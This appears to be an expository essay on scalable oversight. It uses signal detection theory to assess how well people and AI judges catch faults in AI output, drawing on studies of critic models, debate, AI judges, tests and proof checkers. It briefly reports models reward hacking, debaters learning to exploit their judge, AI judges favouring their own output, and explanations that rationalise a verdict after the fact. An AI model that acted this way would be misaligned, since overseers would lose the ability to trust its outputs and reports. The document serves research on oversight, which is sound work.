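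Most of the gain from showing people eight complaints was probably in sensitivity, although the complaints could also have made people more inclined to find fault. The published averages imply that people made about 1.35 criticisms per summary with help and 0.85 without, but the writers of the flawed summaries considered similar shares of them valid, 71% with help and 73% without. If people had only lowered their standards, the valid share should have dropped further, because the extra criticisms would have been the ones they were least sure of. Nobody can calculate sensitivity (d′) from these results, though, because the study had no set of summaries known to be free of faults.

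In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train a model to critique programs rather than summaries. A critic trained on people's approval could learn to write impressive criticism of faults that don't exist. To reduce this risk, the researchers had contractors insert bugs into ChatGPT's programs and describe each bug before comparing critiques. The contractors could then check whether a critique identified the bug they had inserted, instead of guessing from its tone.

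The critic caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. It also invented many more problems. The researchers could adjust how many problems the critic raised, which works like changing a threshold, because longer lists contained more real bugs and more invented ones.

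Adding a person to the critic helped more. Contractors who started from the critic's draft often deleted comments and sometimes added their own. Their reviews were about as thorough as the critic's but contained fewer invented problems. The critic alone did not achieve as good a combination at any review length. Compared with contractors working alone, these teams found more real problems but also invented more, so part of their advantage could come from a lower threshold for reporting a problem.

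McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, a second contractor who read the critique lowered the rating substantially 24% of the time. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours the critic because the 24% covers only answers it had criticised, which probably contained more faults to begin with.

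A critic may make the faults it leaves out harder to find, because a reviewer can easily take a short list of problems as a good sign. Radiologists made this mistake with scans that an AI had not marked. Saunders and colleagues found that a model could often recognize a poor answer without identifying the fault in its critique. The model was better at choosing between two answers when it used its own scores than when it used the severity of the faults in its critiques. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

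### Evidence instead of verdicts

An AI assistant can also give its verdict directly. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) showed 295 adults 80 faces, each with a card predicting whether the face was real or synthetic. Some participants read that the predictions came from an AI, and others that they came from people. The researchers had made up all the predictions, and half were wrong.

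The supposed source of the guidance made no significant difference. Participants were right 66% of the time with AI guidance and 67% with human guidance. They agreed with 76% of the correct predictions and 43% of the wrong ones. Pearson and colleagues conclude that participants used the guidance strategically, relying on it more when it was useful.

But someone who ignored the cards would also agree more often with the correct ones. The paper reports 67% accuracy without guidance, so this person would agree with 67% of correct predictions and 33% of wrong ones. The cards therefore raised agreement by about 9 percentage points when they were right and 10 when they were wrong. Participants leaned towards the guidance but became no better at judging faces. The paper calls this tendency a bias towards answering "real", but its formula treats correct guidance as the signal, so the result measures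 how readily people followed the cards.

Guidance that is wrong half the time can't help people who follow it, so the experiment shows how strongly advice influences people, not how useful a good adviser would be. The unaided figure also comes from an earlier group of participants, in which the chosen faces had averaged about 71%. If that is the fairer baseline, the guidance slightly reduced sensitivity.

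Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a kind of help that did raise sensitivity. They asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict, and the researchers could show people any part of this work. They concentrated on 280 sentences that the fact-checker was unsure about, on which its verdicts were right only about 60% of the time.

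Of nine kinds of help, only the search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, clearly improved overall accuracy. The table compares this with the guidance on faces. A positive c means that people leaned towards the AI's verdict or the card.

| | Agreed when the verdict was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, no guidance (estimated) | 67% | 33% | 0.88 | 0 |
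| Faces, with guidance | 76% | 43% | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Fact-checking, no help | 71% | 39% | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Fact-checking, with quotations | 79% | 36% | 1.18 | 0.23 |

People who read the quotations but not the AI's verdict reached the same answer as the AI more often when it was right, but not when it was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were right up to 86% of the time where the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out, as they would if the verdict had mainly moved people towards the AI's answer.

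People did at least as well in a larger follow-up with quotations, which makes the first good result, one among nine, less likely to have been luck. By a later round, the same pool of people had become more practised, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. The quotations no longer helped them, and showing them everything, including the verdict and the AI's confidence, made them less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether an aid still helps its users.

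Jain and colleagues also divided the work between the AI fact-checker and people according to the AI's confidence. The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that agreed. When they accepted its confident verdicts and left the uncertain ones to people with quotations, accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. This lets people focus on doubtful cases, but they never review the AI's confident mistakes.

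### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, the judge has to choose one of two answers, so she can't improve her score by becoming more suspicious or more lenient. Higher accuracy in a debate experiment is therefore better evidence of sensitivity than a higher catch rate in a critique experiment.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, took questions from the same reading collection as Wen and colleagues but hid the passages from the judges. The debaters could quote the passage, and a program marked every quotation that matched the text. Human judges were right 60% of the time with only the question and the two answers, and 88% of the time after a debate. In signal detection theory, that is a rise in d′, a measure of how well judges can tell the right answer from the wrong one, from about 0.4 to 1.7. Judges were right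 78% of the time with a single adviser, who defended the right answer in half the cases and the wrong one in the rest.

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. With a single adviser, this made an AI judge less accurate, just as approval training made human evaluators less accurate in Wen and colleagues' experiment. In debate, it made the AI judge more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the debater arguing for the right answer more than its opponent. If this holds generally, developers could train debaters to win without making judges easier to mislead.

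Much of the success probably came from the marked quotations. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell. A verified quotation stays a valid cue however well the debaters write, although they can still quote selectively. When human judges erred, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had chosen weak quotations.

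In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without a hidden text or verified quotations. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve with a single adviser.

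The increase from 41% to 57.6% overstates what people learned. They began below 50% partly because the researchers had balanced the groups between people with true and false beliefs about each topic. A debate that confused everyone into guessing would have raised accuracy to 50%. The published percentages imply that there were 92 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. If we add the other participants who read a debate before a group discussion, about 61% were right, which is reliably better than chance but corresponds to a d′ of only 0.4.

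Other results support the view that debate works best when judges can check something. Carro and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which short debates didn't help people with hard reading questions, and others in which debate gave AI judges little benefit when they had the same information as the debaters. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), however, human judges were right about 70% of the time after debates on disputed factual claims, and debate worked better than a single adviser.

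Overseers usually know which answer the AI prefers, and this may bias them before they hear any arguments. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation with questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They told participants that the AI was right most of the time. It was right on 75% of the questions, so a participant who accepted every answer would have scored 75%. Participants were right 69% of the time after talking to the AI, and 73% of the time if they first read arguments for both answers. That difference could be due to chance, but those who read the arguments did better on the questions the AI got wrong.

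In a second experiment, 106 freelancers saw an AI's answer to each question and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Those who saw only the answer scored 74%, and those who also got the AI's suggestions about what to look up scored 73%. The research made both groups more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

In 72 conversations in the first experiment, the participant chose the right answer although the AI had originally given the wrong one. In 40 of them, the participant had caught the AI contradicting itself, combined information from several questions, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model whose wrong answers are consistent. RLHF removed many such contradictions from the arguments in Wen and colleagues' reading task, so looking for contradictions may also depend on a surface cue.

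Researchers have begun training models with debate, using AI judges instead of people. In a 2026 experiment cited by Carro and colleagues, debate training led to less reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task properly) than ordinary training with AI feedback. In another experiment they cite, debate training improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

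### AI systems as judges

An AI judge can read everything, which removes one reason for relying on surface cues. It may also be more sensitive than people. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* compared 19 models with 1,667 adults on the same portraits. The best models from June 2026 matched adults in their twenties and thirties, and two of the five models released in July did better.

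| | AI portraits caught | Real photographs flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in their twenties | | | 2.3 | about 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 2% | 3.1 | 0.44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 23% | 3.4 | −0.97 |

Claude Fable 5 had the highest sensitivity (d′) but flagged almost a quarter of the real photographs as AI-made, so its average accuracy across real and AI-made images was 88.6%, about the same as for adults in their twenties. With the same sensitivity and no bias toward either answer, it would have scored about 96%.

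A model's leaning toward calling images real or AI-made is easier to correct than a poor ability to tell them apart. The models rated their confidence, and Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, so a user could test it on labelled images and choose a confidence level below which to ignore its flags. The user would have to repeat this for every new model because the leanings varied widely. Claude Opus 4.8 called 87% of all the images AI-made, while Llama 4 Maverick called nearly all of them real.

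The judgments were also unstable. The researchers showed each model four labelled examples before the test, then repeated the test with different examples. Across six rounds, the models changed their answer at least once on about a quarter of the images, though some of these changes were random and would have occurred even with identical examples.

The models' explanations were a poor guide to whether their verdicts were right. When models mentioned overly smooth skin, they were right more often than usual for AI-made portraits, but 78 percentage points less often than usual for real ones. They had apparently described whatever would support their verdict, so a person reading such an explanation learns little beyond the verdict. None of the explanations mentioned guessing, whereas about half of the human participants said they had relied partly on intuition.

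AI judges don't do well at telling human from AI output in every setting. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested nine older models on spoken conversations. On average, the models classified 45% correctly, compared with 73% for people, and several labeled almost everything human.

AI judges also respond to presentation, which is the more serious problem for correctness judgments. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave leading models pairs of machine-learning research proposals that were identical except for one planted flaw. The models often failed to pick the sound proposal, and the order of the two affected their choices. They favoured proposals that were specific, described their procedures openly and followed common practice, even when those features contained the flaw. A hurried human reviewer would probably reward the same qualities.

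Models may also favour their own work. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that the models preferred their output to better human work. A developer who uses a model to judge its own answers, or those of a closely related model, could therefore reward the model's habits instead of quality.

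Adding AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate after instructing some of the judges to start from a false belief. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 17% of the time and a wrong one 9% of the time. In panels of different models, minority judges abandoned a correct answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time. The judges in the mixed panels also had varied personas, which may explain part of the benefit.

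AI judges can miss the same things people miss. In the portrait study, 15 of the 19 models were worse at recognising ChatGPT's portraits than those from Google's Imagen 3, as people were. An AI second reader will therefore catch fewer of a person's misses than its overall accuracy suggests.

### Tests and later outcomes

Running a program on an input and checking the result tests correctness without relying on how the code looks. The sensitivity of this method depends on which inputs the tests cover. If a fault appears on a share q of possible inputs, the chance that n randomly chosen tests reveal it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a fault that appears on 1% of inputs, three tests will reveal it 3% of the time and 300 tests 95% of the time. A computer can run 300 tests as easily as three, and the tests produce no false alarms if the expected results are right.

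The hard part of testing a program is knowing what results to expect. A computer can check that a sorting program has kept every item and put them in order, and it can compare the output of a faster version of a program with the original's. But when a program summarises medical records, somebody must decide what a good summary contains, and the test is only as good as that person's judgment.

Tests also lose value when developers train models on them, as Wen and colleagues showed with a model that learned to pass a problem's two easiest tests. Developers can reserve some tests for evaluation only. If a model passes nearly all the training tests but fails many of the reserved tests, its training score is no longer a good measure of correctness.

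Overseers can also wait for the outcome, since some faults appear only in use. A cancer that a radiologist missed may show up on a later scan, and a client can see whether a freelancer completes a job. Researchers needed such outcomes to show that good freelance proposals no longer predicted good work.

Outcomes are an incomplete check on reviewers. A company learns how approved programs perform but not how rejected ones would have performed, so it can more easily identify faulty programs its reviewers approved than good ones they rejected. Subtle faults may go unnoticed or take years to surface, and by then the company may have replaced the model several times. Waiting for outcomes also offers no protection against an AI agent that could do irreversible harm.

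### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a proof checker can almost completely replace human judgment of a long argument. An author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The program rejects any proof with an invalid step, however fluent the explanation.

This became important in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Human referees could not have read so many papers carefully in a short time. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

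A sign error in a long calculation has no surface cue. The wrong symbol looks much like the right one, and a reader who trusts the surrounding argument may miss it, but a proof checker rejects any step that depends on it. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Readers still had to judge the whole argument in the remaining papers, roughly 400 of them.

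People still have to decide whether the formal theorem in a proof checker matches the claim in the paper. Suppose the claim is that every object of a certain kind has some property, but the formal definition accidentally describes objects that can't exist. The theorem is then true only because there are no such objects, just as it is true that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square. The checker correctly accepts the proof, but the proof shows nothing about the objects in the paper.

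Small conventions can cause the same problem. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A person who forgets this may write a formula that looks exactly like the one in the paper but means something else, which makes its familiar appearance a misleading surface cue.

Still, the remaining task is much smaller. A mathematician can compare a theorem and its definitions with the paper line by line, even if the proof would take months to read. Two people can also translate the claim into formal language separately and have a computer check that their versions are equivalent. This helps catch slips, but not a misunderstanding they share. People must also decide whether a theorem is interesting, which no proof checker can do.

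The method works only for claims that someone can state formally. Programmers can prove that a sorting program always sorts, but nobody has a formal definition of a fair hiring decision or a well-designed experiment.

### Measuring the overseers

For all other work, an organisation that relies on human or AI judges needs to know how well they judge the current model's output. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that research is of little help here, because most studies are conceptual or use artificial checking tasks with indirect measures of success. An organisation can measure how well its judges do by adding test cases to its ordinary work, as the Houston fingerprint laboratory did.

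To test a reviewer, an organisation needs some outputs with known faults and some that experts have checked thoroughly and found sound. From the share of each that she flags, it can calculate d′, which measures how well she distinguishes faulty outputs from sound ones, and c, which measures how reluctant she is to flag an output. If d′ has fallen since the last model, she needs new cues, better tools or more time. If only c has risen, the organisation could remind her how much harm a missed fault does.

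Small tests give very uncertain answers. The variance of d′ is approximately:

H(1 − H) / [n₁ × φ(Z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n₂ × φ(Z(F))²]

Here H and F are the hit and false-alarm rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of faulty and sound outputs, and φ is the height of the normal curve at that point. The reviewer who relied on the deeper cue had a hit rate of 45%, a false-alarm rate of 13% and a d′ of 1. With 100 faulty and 100 sound programs, the 95% margin of error on her d′ is about 0.4. With only ten faulty programs, it is more than 0.8, so the organisation couldn't tell her apart from the reviewer with outdated weights, whose d′ was 0.45. The organisation may need to combine results from several reviewers, which shows how the group is doing but can hide one who has fallen behind.

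Planting faults also makes them more common, so reviewers should miss a smaller share of them. But reviewers must not be able to recognise the planted faults, and someone must remove them all before the work is used.

### Planted faults and yesterday's errors

People who plant faults tend to choose familiar ones. If the newest model no longer makes those mistakes, reviewers may catch every planted fault and still miss most of the real ones. Their measured d′ would then be high because the planted faults contain cues that the model's real faults no longer have.

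McAleese and colleagues describe this difficulty in their own data. The planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find than ChatGPT's natural bugs, but they were also different in kind. The natural bugs in the test were more realistic but easier to find than average, because a contractor had already caught each one. Neither set contained natural bugs that everyone had missed, which are the ones that matter most for oversight.

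The researchers made the planted bugs subtler by asking contractors to check that the critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. They gave the contractors a newer critic twice during the project. They also suggest training models to insert subtle bugs that resemble their natural errors. An organisation could do this with each new model, although the bugs a model inserts may still differ from the errors it makes naturally.

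Testing reviewers on fresh samples from the new model avoids this problem. Experts can examine a random sample of its ordinary outputs for far longer than a normal review allows, then check which of the faults they find were missed by the regular reviewers. This takes a lot of expert time, especially when faults are rare. If 2% of programs are faulty, experts would have to examine about 5,000 to find 100 faulty ones. They could examine fewer programs by combining a small natural sample with many planted faults and checking whether the regular reviewers catch both kinds of fault equally well.

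Even this comparison probably overstates how well reviewers judge real work. *Tampered ML* notes that judging a single planted flaw next to an otherwise identical sound version is easier than judging real work, which may have several interacting weaknesses and no sound version for comparison.

### When nobody knows the right answer

On the hardest work, even experts with plenty of time may be unable to say which outputs are faulty. Having two reviewers can partly solve this, because the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many faults both missed. If one finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's faults. If she also found half of all the faults, her 15 imply a total of 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain.

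The calculation assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent. If both rely on the same surface cues, they will find the same obvious faults and miss the same subtle ones, so their lists will overlap almost completely. The estimate of remaining faults will then be close to zero, even if the work is full of the subtle faults that oversight is supposed to detect. The estimate would be more reliable if the reviewers used very different methods, such as one reading the code and the other only running it.

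Researchers can also create a knowledge gap by giving a task to people who can't check the answers themselves, then score their judgments against those of experts who can. Recchia and colleagues did this with questions on law and medicine, and Khan and colleagues did it by hiding the passage from the judges. If a method helps laypeople supervise a model that knows more than they do, it may also help experts supervise a model that knows more than any expert.

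That step is uncertain, because future models may reason better than their judges. Khan and colleagues point out that their debaters only had more information. A model that reasons better could win with an argument that no judge can follow, and quotations wouldn't help. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend testing how well a method works as questions get harder and models more capable. If reviewers' d′ falls steadily as experts make the questions harder, the organisation should expect an even lower d′ on questions that the experts can't answer, and should limit what it lets the model do there without another safeguard.
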